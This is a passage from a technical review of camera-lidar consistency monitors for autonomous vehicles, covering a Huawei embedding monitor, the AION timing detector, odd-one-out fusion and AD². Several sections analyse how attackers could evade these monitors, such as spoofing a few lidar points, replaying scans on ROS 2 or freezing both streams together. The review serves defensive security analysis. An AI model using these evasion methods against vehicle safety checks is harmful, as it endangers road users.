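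The correlation between D and PointRCNN's accuracy is indirect. The drives used to measure D had no object labels, so the accuracy figures came from another part of KITTI, and the two sets of measurements were matched by noise level. Both get worse as noise increases, but this does not show that D can predict how badly PointRCNN will do on a particular frame.

### The assumption about attackers

The monitor relies on the assumption that two sensors will almost never be wrong at the same time and still agree. This is reasonable for accidents, since a dirty lens doesn't tend to cause a matching error in the lidar. Chen, Liu and Pei extend the assumption to attackers, writing that attacking both sensors consistently "should be extremely hard", but they offer no evidence for this. An attacker chooses the errors, so the low odds of two errors matching by accident don't show that a consistent attack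 is hard.

Later work on spoofing has weakened the assumption. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) simulated matching forgeries in camera and lidar data and reported an 85.5% success rate over 400 KITTI scenes. An attacker does not always need to spoof both sensors. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes an attack that places false lidar points so that they stay consistent with the real camera image.

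Attacks on the camera alone may be a bigger problem for this design. A perturbation with an ε of 8 can make an object detector miss a car without moving the car's outline in the image. The monitor uses only early layers, which respond mainly to edges and local texture and don't recognize whole objects. Its score might therefore hardly change when the object detector fails completely, even if the attacker doesn't know about the monitor. Nobody seems to have measured this, but the possibility is a reason to doubt that agreement between pixels and points is good evidence that the object detector is working correctly.

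If the score did rise, a white-box attacker could push it back down with orthogonal PGD, since D has a usable gradient almost everywhere.

### Sixty false points among 20,000

Because D is an average over the whole scene, a small local change has little effect on it. In 2019, Cao and colleagues took 60 as the largest number of lidar points that they could spoof reliably. Suppose that 60 of the 20,000 points in the camera's view are false, that genuine points have an average distance of 1, and that the false ones have a distance of 4. Then

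D = (19,940 × 1 + 60 × 4) / 20,000 = 1.009.

The score rises by less than 1%. If D varies between clean frames with a standard deviation of 0.05, a threshold that allows 5% false alarms would be about 1.08. The attacker could add more than 500 such points before reaching it. All of these numbers except the 60 are invented. The real monitor averages over grid positions, and several points may share one position. A false point can also affect neighbouring positions through the convolutions. But a false object that covers a small part of the view will still contribute a small part of the average.

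The published fault test could not have revealed this weakness, because blur affects the whole image, calibration errors move every point, and the artificial noise was spread throughout the scan. Chen, Liu and Pei also tried one local fault, a black patch that imitates something covering the lens, but did not include it in the 98.1. The covered region stands out clearly in their map of dₚ for that fault.

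One remedy is to use that map to score each region separately. If a window around the false object holds 100 points, 60 of them false, its average is (40 × 1 + 60 × 4) / 100 = 2.8, far above normal. But local scores are more prone to false alarms, because averages over fewer points vary more and there are many windows to check. With 200 windows and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, a clean frame would set off ten alarms on average. Keeping false alarms to 5% of frames would require a rate of about 0.025% per window, and therefore a much higher threshold.

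*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) provides evidence from a related problem, in which cars share feature maps computed from their lidar scans. An attacker in one car sends false features that make another vehicle appear 0.5 to 2 metres from its true position. The attack alters about 400 of 140,000 map positions, or 0.3%, the same share as 60 points in 20,000. With a false alarm rate of 5%, a detector that compared whole maps caught only 7% to 10% of these attacks. Comparing the maps only around the affected vehicle raised this to between 96% and 99% in simulation and 80.5% on real recordings.

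Most of that gain came from the local check detecting unusually strong features, which an attacker could avoid sending. The attack had multiplied its false features by up to three to make them more persuasive. When the features were of normal strength, the check's detection rate was only 9% to 15%. The attack then worked less often, but it still moved the vehicle close to the chosen position in 42% to 68% of cases. The tests also scored only the vehicle under attack, so they leave out the extra false alarms from checking everything else in the scene.

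Local scoring would not help where the mask is zero. If an attacker suppresses the lidar echoes from a pedestrian, the monitor has no points to compare there, and those positions drop out of both the average and any local score. Even without an attack, part of the image has no lidar coverage, because the KITTI lidar covers 26.8 degrees vertically and the cameras about 35, according to Geiger and colleagues. An alarm for missing expected points could cover some of these cases, but Chen, Liu and Pei do not include one.

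*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes an attack that used electromagnetic signals to inject more than 16,000 false points, forming a wall around the sensor. A monitor that averages over the scene would be much more likely to detect this attack than one that adds 60 points shaped like the back of a car.

### A classifier instead of an average

*Cal or No Cal?* applies the same idea to calibration errors alone. Its first stage trains two shortened ResNet-18 branches with a contrastive loss at each position. Its second stage freezes the branches, joins their embeddings and trains a classifier to detect whether the sensors are calibrated. The score is the classifier's output rather than an average distance.

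*Cal or No Cal?* also uses cleaner training data. Chen, Liu and Pei draw their artificial calibration errors from ranges that start at zero, so some pairs labelled as mismatched are almost perfectly aligned. *Cal or No Cal?* counts errors of up to 2 centimetres and 0.3 degrees as calibrated and trains on miscalibrations of at least 4 centimetres and 0.5 degrees. This gap keeps nearly identical inputs from getting opposite labels.

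On 4,541 frames from a KITTI drive not used in training, the classifier detected 98.2% of a mixed set of errors and raised no false alarms. It detected 98.0% of rotations between 0.5 and 1 degree. An earlier learned detector had found almost all of these rotations, but more than a fifth of its alarms were false. The new classifier also detected 88% to 93% of errors in the camera's focal length and image centre, although it was not trained on them. These are strong results, but the frames cover less than eight minutes of driving, and the tests leave out errors close to the boundary between the two classes.

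*Cal or No Cal?* uses no mask and reports that masking makes a negligible difference. This appears to contradict the Huawei ablation, in which Chen, Liu and Pei's monitor did four points worse without the mask. The likely reason for the difference is that a classifier can learn to ignore blank positions, while a plain average includes them all.

*Cal or No Cal?* does not test attacks either, and there is little reason to expect its classifier to be more resistant. The classifier was trained only on errors that move every lidar point at once, so it never learned to detect errors in just 60 of them. It also averages over the scene, but only after three further convolutional layers, which could in principle amplify a local mismatch. A white-box attacker could also target the classifier itself, because it is a trained network, the kind of detector that did worst in Carlini and Wagner's tests.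 It needs 26.5 milliseconds per frame on an A100 graphics processor, which is fast enough for ten frames a second.

The lead author has since moved further towards fault detection. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) detects when a lidar has rotated relative to the car, using only the apparent motion of stationary objects between scans. It doesn't use the camera, so it does not compare two sensors.

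### What is known about attacks on such embeddings

No published study appears to have tested a camera–lidar embedding detector against spoofed signals or gradient attacks. The nearest case is AION. Shahriar and colleagues trained its embeddings to check timing and tested them against forged timestamps. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) review 48 studies of attacks on driving perception and list the absence of defences that account for consistency between sensors as a research gap. The Huawei monitor is one such defence, so the absence is not complete, but their finding is consistent with the lack of tests.

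Two other learned checks do address attacks. *Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Vehicle Sensor Data Abstraction and Attack Detection* (2019) adapted a calibration network called RegNet to detect two kinds of tampering with KITTI images, one that filled in part of the picture and one that shifted it. Neither was optimised to fool the detector. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) compares distances in the scene instead of embeddings. It estimates depth from two cameras with a trained model, compares it with the lidar's depth and raises an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends using disagreement between camera and radar as a warning signal in future systems, but notes that it does not always reveal which sensor is at fault. Chen, Liu and Pei report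 the same limitation.

The best evidence on whether contrastive embeddings resist attack comes from outside driving. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which map images, sounds and text to a shared set of embeddings. They chose a target, such as a piece of text, and used PGD to change an image until its embedding was close to that of the target. The loss was simply

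1 − cos(a, b),

where a is the embedding of the altered image and b that of the target. With perturbations of the usual size, classifiers that relied on these embeddings gave the attacker's chosen answer more than 99% of the time.

The altered images often matched their false targets more closely than the members of genuine pairs matched each other. This would push a mismatch detector's AUROC below 0.5. The attacker did not always need the target network's parameters. Images computed using other, publicly available encoders fooled ImageBind every time and AudioCLIP 90% of the time.

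It is uncertain how far this applies to the Huawei monitor. ImageBind gives each image a single embedding from a deep network, so an attacker has to move only one. The monitor compares thousands of embeddings from shallow layers, each depending on a small part of the image. Changing a few pixel values has less effect there, and making a whole image match the wrong scan could require much larger changes, but most attackers would not need to do that. To hide one car, they have to fool the object detector and keep the monitor's average near normal, and most of the scene already matches.

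*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) defends against such embedding attacks by rebuilding each input several times with a generative model and combining the results. This cut the attacks' success on ImageBind to nearly zero. In a sensor monitor, which detects small misalignments, the rebuilt image would have to keep edges within a pixel or two of their original positions. The defence would also have to withstand attackers who optimise through the generative model, which many defences of image classifiers failed to do.

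## Checking that camera and lidar frames come from the same moment: AION

A camera image and a lidar scan can both be accurate and still conflict if the car pairs an image with a scan from a different moment. Shahriar and colleagues designed an attack, DejaVu, that causes this mismatch by falsifying only the timing. The same group then built AION, which compares the contents of recent images and scans to detect whether one stream is delayed.

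### What one late frame does

Shahriar and colleagues measured the effect by mean average precision (mAP), a score for object detectors that runs from 0 to 100. It falls when a detector misses objects, reports ones that aren't there or puts their boxes in the wrong place. On KITTI, they delayed the lidar by one frame, a tenth of a second, and fed both streams to MVXNet, a network that fuses camera and lidar data. The mAP for cars fell from 84.1 to 9.7, a drop of 88.5%. For pedestrians it fell from 87.6 to 34.2, and for cyclists from 73.2 to 32.9. Delaying the camera instead made almost no difference, because MVXNet relies mainly on the lidar.

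A detector can find a car and still be marked wrong for misplacing it, so the 88.5% does not mean that the network overlooked nearly nine cars in ten. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres a second towards a parked vehicle 4 metres long. In a scan that is a tenth of a second old, the vehicle is 1 metre too far away. The old and true positions share 3 of the 5 metres they cover together, so their intersection over union is 0.6. KITTI usually requires 0.7 for cars, so the detection counts as an error. With a delay of five frames, MVXNet moved boxes towards where objects had been and also missed some objects entirely.

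BEVFusion, a newer fusion network, was less sensitive to lidar delay on nuScenes, but its mAP for cars still fell from 88.8 to 30.5 when the lidar was one frame late. A one-frame camera delay lowered it by only 7.4%. When both sensors were one frame late, so that their frames matched each other but were both out of date, mAP fell to 9.6.

A network that tracks cars from frame to frame showed a different pattern. Delaying the camera by three frames reduced its tracking accuracy by 73%. Delaying both streams by the same five frames reduced accuracy by only 1.4%, while random delays of up to five frames reduced it by 60.5%.

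Other groups have found similar weaknesses. In *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues tested four fusion algorithms in several kinds of traffic. All four performed worse as sensor delays grew, and lidar delays did more harm than camera delays. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports an experiment in which a one-second lidar delay made BEVFusion miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

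### How attackers falsify the time

An attacker can misalign camera and lidar frames by tampering with the clocks. The computers in a car's network keep time by following whichever device advertises the best clock. In a test network of Raspberry Pi computers, Shahriar and colleagues added a device that advertised a better clock than the others and so became the reference. It then set the time back by 0.2 seconds every 0.22 seconds. The camera and lidar computers recovered from each jump at different speeds, so the fusion computer paired frames from different moments even though their timestamps agreed to within its tolerance of 0.1 seconds.

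An attacker who controls a sensor's computer can also write false timestamps. A third option is to impersonate the sensor. ROS 2, the messaging software in many driving systems, does not check by default who sent a message, so an attacker on the network can record lidar scans and publish them again with new timestamps.

Shahriar and colleagues tried impersonation in a simulator running Autoware, an open-source driving system. They published each old scan just before the next real one was due, which made the system more likely to use it. In one run, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. The attack requires access to the car's internal network, and they did not test it on a real car.

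Cryptographic signatures offer only partial protection. Finkenzeller and colleagues assume that the sensor data are authentic and unaltered, and their attacks instead delay messages or disturb the clocks. A signature can prove that a scan came from the lidar, but the signed timestamp will still be wrong if the lidar's clock was wrong. AION therefore ignores the timestamps and uses the contents of the camera and lidar frames to check whether they come from the same moment.

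### Embeddings that change gradually with time

AION gives each whole image and each whole scan a single embedding of 256 numbers, whereas the Huawei monitor compares many small regions. In the KITTI version, two existing networks first extract features from the image and the scan. The nuScenes version uses features that BEVFusion has already computed from six cameras and the lidar. A small encoder, shared by both sensors, then turns each sensor's features into an embedding.

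During training, Shahriar and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity Sᵢⱼ between the embedding of image i and that of scan j, for every pair in a batch. The loss has two parts:

L = Σᵢ (Sᵢᵢ − 1)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ λᵢⱼ max(0, Sᵢⱼ)²

The first sum covers pairs from the same moment. The second covers pairs from different moments, with a weight that depends on how far apart they are:

λᵢⱼ = tanh(|i − j| / T)

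The constant T sets how quickly the weight approaches 1. With T = 3, the weight is 0.32 for frames one step apart and almost 1 for frames ten steps apart. If an image and a scan have a similarity of 0.8, the penalty is about 0.32 × 0.64 = 0.21 in the first case and 0.64 in the second.

A standard contrastive loss would penalise both pairs equally. This would train the encoder to exaggerate tiny differences, because two frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same street. The graded weights let similarity fall gradually as the time gap grows. The disadvantage is that a short delay lowers the similarity less than a long one, even though a one-frame delay was enough to ruin MVXNet's results.

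### From similarities to an alarm

On the road, AION keeps a short history of embeddings from each sensor. In the main tests, each history had three entries, with wider gaps between older ones. AION compares every image embedding with every lidar embedding, producing a three-by-three similarity matrix. If the sensors are synchronized, the high values should lie on the diagonal.

AION finds the best alignment with dynamic time warping, a classical method for matching two sequences that run at different speeds. Each possible alignment is a path through the matrix from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving one cell right, down or diagonally at each step. A path's reward is the sum of the similarities in the cells it passes through. For the cell in row n and column m, the published algorithm of Shahriar and colleagues computes R(n, m), the highest reward of any path from the start to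 that cell. This is the cell's own similarity plus the largest R among the cells above, to the left and diagonally above left, ignoring any outside the matrix. The reward of the best full path is R(w, w), the value in the last cell, where w is the number of entries in the history.

Take three successive moments A, B and C in moving traffic, with these invented similarities:

| | Scan A | Scan B | Scan C |
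|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Image B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Image C | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The calculation along one of the best paths is

R(1,1) = 1.0

R(1,2) = 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2

R(2,2) = 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2

R(2,3) = 0.2 + 2.2 = 2.4

R(3,3) = 1.0 + 2.4 = 3.4

Now suppose an attacker freezes the camera on an image Z, taken just before A. If Z has a similarity of 0.2 to scan A and 0 to the other two, every row of the matrix is (0.2, 0, 0). The best path runs down the first column and then along the bottom row, for a total of only 0.6.

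Shahriar and colleagues describe an alarm score that is near zero when the reward is close to w and rises as the reward falls. They give no explicit formula, but w − R(w, w) fits the description. This formula gives 3 − 3.4 = −0.4 for the normal frames and 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 for the frozen camera, so the two are easy to tell apart.

### Results when one sensor is late

Shahriar and colleagues tested seven timing patterns on KITTI and nuScenes. A new ten-frame attack began every 25 frames. They counted a history as attacked if at least half of its image and scan pairs contained a misplaced frame. The table gives the AUROC when they altered only the camera stream and when they altered both streams.

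| Pattern | What happens to the frames | Camera only: KITTI | Camera only: nuScenes | Both: KITTI | Both: nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | One frame repeats for the whole attack | 0.9717 | 0.9791 | 0.1274 | 0.0983 |
| Reversal | Frames arrive in reverse order | 0.9398 | 0.9554 | 0.5218 | 0.5095 |
| Random | Random recent frames replace the current ones | 0.9214 | 0.9572 | 0.9092 | 0.9394 |
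| Jitter | The delay varies at random | 0.9583 | 0.9283 | 0.9149 | 0.9060 |
| Burst | Short freezes alternate with normal frames | 0.9255 | 0.9541 | 0.8720 | 0.9365 |
| Drift | The delay grows steadily | 0.9425 | 0.9463 | 0.9331 | 0.9433 |
| Scheduler | Delays follow the rota of a busy processor | 0.9611 | 0.9494 | 0.9034 | 0.9369 |

AION's average AUROC across both datasets was 0.9493 for attacks on the camera and 0.9495 for attacks on the lidar. On most patterns, it did better than two simpler detectors, one that looked for irregular timestamps and one that measured the correlation between camera and lidar features.

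The detection rates are less impressive. With fewer than 1% false alarms allowed, AION caught 25% to 49% of the attacked histories on nuScenes when one sensor was late. On KITTI the rate ranged from 3% for bursts to 71% for the scheduler pattern, both on the camera. Each attack produces several histories, so the chance of catching it at least once should be higher, but Shahriar and colleagues do not report that figure. Several of the KITTI rates are simple fractions, such as 1/30 and 5/7, which suggests there were few test cases.

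None of the seven patterns is a steady delay of one frame, which cut MVXNet's mAP for cars by 88.5%. Jitter and drift include one-frame delays but mix them with longer ones. It is therefore unknown how well AION detects the shortest harmful delay.

AION runs quickly. On nuScenes, the shared encoder took 1.74 milliseconds on an older graphics card, and the dynamic time warping took 1.52 milliseconds on the main processor. The total of 3.26 milliseconds is about 3% to 7% of the time available per frame in a system that handles 10 to 20 frames a second. This excludes the networks that extract the features, which BEVFusion has to run anyway. Histories of three or five entries gave the best results. Longer histories would take more computation, and accuracy generally fell with seven or more entries.

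Shahriar and colleagues also ran AION on a network of small computers under the clock attack from DejaVu. The alarm score rose with the size of the timing error and fell back to a low level after the attack ended.

### When both streams are altered together

The headline AUROC for attacks on both sensors is 0.9195, which Shahriar and colleagues describe as the result "on most attacks". It leaves out the constant and reversal patterns. The other five add up to 4.5326 on KITTI and 4.6621 on nuScenes, so their average is

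(4.5326 + 4.6621) / 10 = 0.9195.

The four omitted values add up to 1.2570. With them included, the average over all seven patterns is

(9.1947 + 1.2570) / 14 = 0.747.

The five attacks differ from the other two mainly in how well the attacker coordinated the two streams. For the five, Shahriar and colleagues deliberately used different settings for the camera and the lidar. For instance, the mean delay in the jitter attack and the rate of drift varied by up to 30%, and the attacks on the two sensors could start at different times. They list no such differences for the constant and reversal attacks, which they describe as perfectly synchronised. The 0.9195 therefore measures how well AION detects a poorly coordinated attack on both sensors. An attacker who applied exactly the same drift to both streams would probably escape detection too, since each image would still arrive with its matching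 scan.

At thresholds that gave fewer than 1% false alarms, AION caught only 6% of the joint constant attacks on KITTI and 0.3% on nuScenes. It caught 0.9% of the joint reversal attacks on nuScenes, but the reported figure for KITTI is 100%. That figure cannot be right if the AUROC of 0.5218 comes from the same test, because a detector that catches every attack at 1% false alarms has an AUROC of at least 0.99.

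### Why frozen frames can look cleaner than normal ones

Shahriar and colleagues say the failure occurs because synchronised attacks keep the similarities on the diagonal high. This explains the result for reversal. If both streams show C, B and A instead of A, B and C, the matrix in the example above stays the same and the reward is again 3.4. AION can then do no better than guess, which matches the measured 0.52 and 0.51.

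The AION paper does not explain why the constant pattern scored 0.13 and 0.10. These values mean that a random attacked history looked cleaner than a random normal one about nine times in ten. A likely reason can be inferred from the printed algorithm. If both sensors freeze on the same moment Z, every image matches every scan, and all nine similarities are 1.0. The diagonal adds up to 3.0, but a path that moves only right and down passes through five cells and adds up to 5.0.

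| Case | Reward on the diagonal | Best reward | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 3.0 | 3.4 | −0.4 |
| Camera frozen on Z | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Both frozen on Z | 3.0 | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| Both reversed | 3.0 | 3.4 | −0.4 |

If AION added up only the diagonal, normal traffic and the double freeze would score the same, so the AUROC would be near 0.5. AION also adds cells off the diagonal, which push the score under attack well below normal.

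Shahriar and colleagues argue that the diagonal is the best path for normal frames and that its reward is about w. With the algorithm as printed, this holds only if the similarities off the diagonal are zero or negative. Otherwise a detour adds to the reward, as it does even for the normal frames in the example. Standard dynamic time warping doesn't have this problem because it minimizes total distance, which extra cells never reduce, whereas the printed algorithm maximizes total similarity.

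Shahriar and colleagues scale each matrix to a range from 0 to 1 when they set thresholds, which could undermine the explanation. If they scale each matrix separately, one with nine equal values has no range to scale, and the result would depend on how the program handles that case. Their code is public, so others can check.

Going back to distances would probably fix only part of the problem. With 1 − S as the distance, normal traffic and the double freeze would both score zero in the example, and the frozen camera would still score 2.8. The AUROC for joint constant attacks should then rise from about 0.1 to about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

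### A delay shared by both sensors

No comparison between the two streams alone can reveal that both are equally late. *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment* (Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two requirements. Relative alignment, the only one AION checks, requires the right time gap between samples, so it is unaffected if all of them shift together. Anchored alignment requires each sample to come from a particular moment.

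The harm from a shared delay depends on what the car does with the data. A shared delay of five frames barely affected the tracker, but a shared delay of one frame cut BEVFusion's mAP for cars to 9.6, lower than delaying the lidar alone did. An attacker who knows about AION and can control both streams therefore has an adaptive attack that needs no gradients and may do more damage than the attack AION catches. Impersonating both sensors would give the attacker that control, but attacking the clocks might not, because the camera and lidar computers recovered from the clock jumps at different speeds.

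Shahriar and colleagues point out that a car waiting at a red light with nothing moving around it also produces frames that all look alike, so an alarm for suspiciously good agreement would go off there too. They propose adding data from motion sensors and from the vehicle's internal bus, which carries signals between its control units, but leave this to future work. The added data would reveal a problem if the wheels were turning while the images and scans stayed the same.

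Motion data should be good at detecting frozen frames but less good at detecting a steady delay shared by the camera and lidar. At constant speed on a straight road, frames from half a second ago show the same motion as current ones. The delay would show only when the car brakes, accelerates or turns, because the change would appear late in the images and scans. The attacker is already inside the car's network, so they may also be able to forge the motion data.

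The DejaVu paper suggests other protections, including signed timestamps from hardware clocks, signed message counters and several independent time sources, such as satellite signals. A signed counter would expose a replayed scan because the scan's number would be out of date. If the car has low confidence in the timing, it could slow down and keep a greater distance.

Shahriar and colleagues also trained a different detector, a one-class support vector machine, on the same kind of three-by-three matrices. This classical method learns the range of normal examples and flags anything outside it, so it could in principle flag a matrix whose values are all unusually high. It reached an AUROC of 0.9678 on KITTI and 0.9853 on nuScenes against constant attacks on both sensors, and 0.9177 and 0.8812 against random attacks.

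These figures do not show that the problem is solved, because the attacks in the two papers seem to have differed. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the good results to a lasting fall in the similarity between camera and lidar, but a perfectly synchronised freeze would keep that similarity high. They also trained this detector on normal frames from the first half of the test data and tested it on the second half, so it may do worse on unfamiliar roads.

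### Attackers who also change the images

Both papers assume an attacker who changes only the timing. This assumption favors the defender, because an attacker who can publish old scans under the lidar's name could probably publish altered ones too. Shahriar and colleagues never altered a pixel or a lidar point to fool AION, so its resistance to gradient attacks is untested.

A white-box attacker would have a usable gradient, because the reward is a sum of cosine similarities along the best path and changes smoothly with the image except where two paths tie. The attacker could delay the lidar and then use PGD to change the current image until its embedding matches that of the old scan. As in the attacks on ImageBind, the attacker would have to move only one embedding per image. However, AION's embeddings come from different networks and a much narrower range of scenes, so the attack may not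 match the high success rates of those on ImageBind.

The nuScenes version has a further weakness because AION and the object detector share BEVFusion's feature extractors, so a perturbation that corrupts the camera features affects both. This could raise the alarm by accident if the corrupted features no longer resemble the lidar features. But an attacker who optimises against AION and the detector together can push the shared features towards both a missed car and a normal alarm score.

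## Naming the sensor or camera view that disagrees: odd-one-out fusion and AD²

The Huawei monitor and AION each compare two streams, so an alarm shows that something is wrong but not which stream is at fault. A third view of the same scene can identify the faulty one, because the two intact views should still agree. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a network to find the input that is inconsistent with the others and exclude it from the fusion.

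### How the odd-one-out network learns

In the driving version, the three inputs are a colour image, a depth map from the lidar and a depth map that another network estimates from a stereo camera pair. Each input has its own feature extractor, pretrained on clean data. The odd-one-out network takes the features z₁, z₂ and z₃ together as input and outputs four probabilities. o₁, o₂ and o₃ are the probabilities that an attacker has altered the image, the lidar depth and the stereo depth, respectively, and o₄ is the probability that all three are intact.

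Every training example gives the network one clean set of features and three sets with one attacked input each. If a star marks the features of an attacked input, the loss is

−log o₄(z₁, z₂, z₃) − log o₁(z₁\*, z₂, z₃) − log o₂(z₁, z₂\*, z₃) − log o₃(z₁, z₂, z₃\*).

A term is about 0.1 if the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if that probability is only 0.1. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, because the program that attacks an input can record which one it altered.

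The four probabilities then control the fusion. Four small networks combine the features in different ways: e₁ leaves out the image, e₂ the lidar depth and e₃ the stereo depth, while e₄ uses everything. The fused result is

o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃ + o₄e₄.

Suppose an attacker alters the image to hide a car. In this simplified example, each small network returns a single score for the presence of a car, although the real ones return features. The numbers are invented.

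| Combination | Car score | Weight if the network blames the image | Weight if it notices nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the image | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Without lidar depth | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Without stereo depth | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Fused score | | 0.856 | 0.145 |

The car survives in the fused result only if the odd-one-out network catches the altered image.

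Yang and colleagues used adversarial training, generating attacked inputs at each step by running PGD against the whole current system, one input at a time. They updated the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers to reduce both the loss above and the object detector's own loss. They did not update the feature extractors, so only about 3% of the parameters needed adversarial training.

Leaving the extractors unchanged also helps preserve accuracy on clean data. In a separate task, the systems judged the sentiment of film reviews from video, sound and text. On clean data, the odd-one-out system was 82% accurate, compared with 61% for adversarial training of the entire network. Under attack, training the entire network gave higher accuracy, but by less than four percentage points.

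### Results on KITTI

Yang and colleagues attacked one input at a time with ten steps of PGD and an ε of about 16. The table gives average precision for cars, which is mAP restricted to one class.

| System | Clean | Image attacked | Lidar depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fusion | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Learned gates, trained on attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
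| Fusion with random odd-one-out answers | 90.1 | 17.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Odd-one-out fusion | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Attacked input known and left out | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

In ordinary fusion, two intact inputs do not compensate for an altered one. The system was almost as vulnerable when the odd-one-out answers were random, so the extra fusion networks are not enough on their own. Like odd-one-out fusion, the gates in the second row scale each input's features by a learned weight and were trained on attacks, but they did far worse. With odd-one-out fusion, pedestrian and cyclist scores fell by at most nine points under any of the attacks.

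The odd-one-out network correctly identified the attacked input in 93.5% of attacks on the image and about 98% of attacks on either depth map. It classified 96.2% of clean inputs as clean, a false alarm rate of 3.8%. The network makes a separate prediction at each position of a feature grid, so these may be percentages of positions rather than of whole frames.

KITTI suits this method because its inputs are highly redundant. Lidar depth alone scores 87.0 for cars and stereo depth alone scores 88.3, so wrongly excluding one input does little harm to detection. The method did worse on cooking videos, where a network classifies the action from pictures, motion and sound. The odd-one-out network recognised only 66.8% of clean inputs as clean, and an attack on the pictures cut action accuracy from 31.4% to 16.8%. Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker detection to the inputs having less information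 in common.

The better results with redundant inputs suggest that the network compares them. But it might partly rely on traces that PGD leaves in the features of the attacked input, which it could recognise without comparing anything. Swapping in an unaltered image from another street could show whether it does, because the image would contradict both depth maps but contain no traces of an attack. The published experiments don't include this test.

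### Whether the attack was strong enough

The attacks were white-box and adaptive, because the odd-one-out network's output is part of the fused result and the attacks' gradient therefore passed through that network. In the example above, an attacker who wants a fused score below 0.5 has to reduce the weight of the combination without the image to about half or less. The attacker could also make the network identify the lidar as the inconsistent sensor, so that the system would discard an intact sensor and keep the altered image.

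However, the attacks maximised only the object detector's loss, with no separate term for making the odd-one-out network classify all inputs as intact. At the start, almost all the weight is on the combination of all three inputs, so the gradient mainly shows how to corrupt the image features. Those first steps may make the odd-one-out network identify the image as the corrupted input, which moves the weight to the combination that excludes the image. To make progress, the attack would then have to undo some of its changes, and it has only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues found defences that looked strong against a ten-step attack but failed against a longer one.

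A stronger attack would pursue the two goals separately, as orthogonal PGD does. One goal is to make the combination of all three inputs miss the car, and the other is to raise o₄. Yang and colleagues do not report such an attack, or one with more steps. They tried three other kinds of attack on the cooking videos, and none did more damage than the main one. The 85.1 for an attacked image is good evidence of robustness to ordinary PGD, but a better attack might lower it considerably. The detection rates are even less certain, because the attacks were optimized to evade detection only where that helped to cause errors.

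### When two inputs are wrong

Yang and colleagues leave attacks on several inputs to future work, and their design does not handle them. None of the four probabilities represents the case where two inputs are altered. Every combination uses at least two of the three inputs, so if an attacker alters two, the system always uses at least one altered input. If the two altered inputs also agree with each other, the system would tend to exclude the intact one as the odd one out.

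This may happen more easily on the road than in the experiment. Yang and colleagues altered the colour image and the stereo depth map separately, but both come from cameras. A painted object in front of the car could affect both inputs, as could an attacker who changes a camera's pixels before the system computes stereo depth. Lidar would then be the odd-one-out network's only intact input.

*MMCert* (2024) gives a provable lower bound on performance when an attacker changes a limited number of pixels in both a colour image and a depth image. It was tested on road segmentation. The bound does not cover PGD, because PGD usually changes every pixel slightly.

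A car with only a camera and a lidar has a more basic problem, because when its two inputs disagree, neither is the odd one out. A trained network could still guess which one is wrong, but only from signs of damage within each input or from earlier sensor readings.

### AD²: three cameras and two moments

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) compares several views from one kind of sensor, the camera. Its detector runs alongside an end-to-end driving system, a network that turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. Such a system may not produce the bounding boxes or segmentations that other checks compare, so AD² uses only the camera images.

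They simulated three attacks in CARLA, a driving simulator:

- Poltergeist, in which sound waves disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture;
- SNAL (Steal Now, Attack Later), which adds ghost objects through a perturbation with an ε of 4 or 8;
- ESIA, in which electromagnetic interference causes coloured strips across the image.

They first tested the attacks on two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for collisions and other violations. Blurring every frame cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5, even though both systems also use lidar, which the attack left intact. The results for the other attacks were erratic. Interfuser scored 100 under some settings of the interference, better than its 74 without an attack, so small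 differences in these scores mean little.

AD² takes six images as input: the left, centre and right camera views at the current moment and one frame earlier. A small image network turns each image into an embedding of 64 numbers. A transformer, a type of network that relates every item in a sequence to every other, then compares the three views from the same moment, whose edges overlap. A second transformer compares the two moments. The final layer classifies the input as normal, Poltergeist, SNAL or ESIA. This output can identify the type of attack, but not which camera disagrees.

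Sahu and colleagues trained AD² on 11,210 pairs of successive moments from one route and tested it on 4,450 pairs from another. It classified every test pair correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds per pair on a graphics processor. However, zero false alarms in 1,780 normal pairs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%, if the pairs are treated as independent. At CARLA's 20 frames a second, a rate of 0.17% would mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds.

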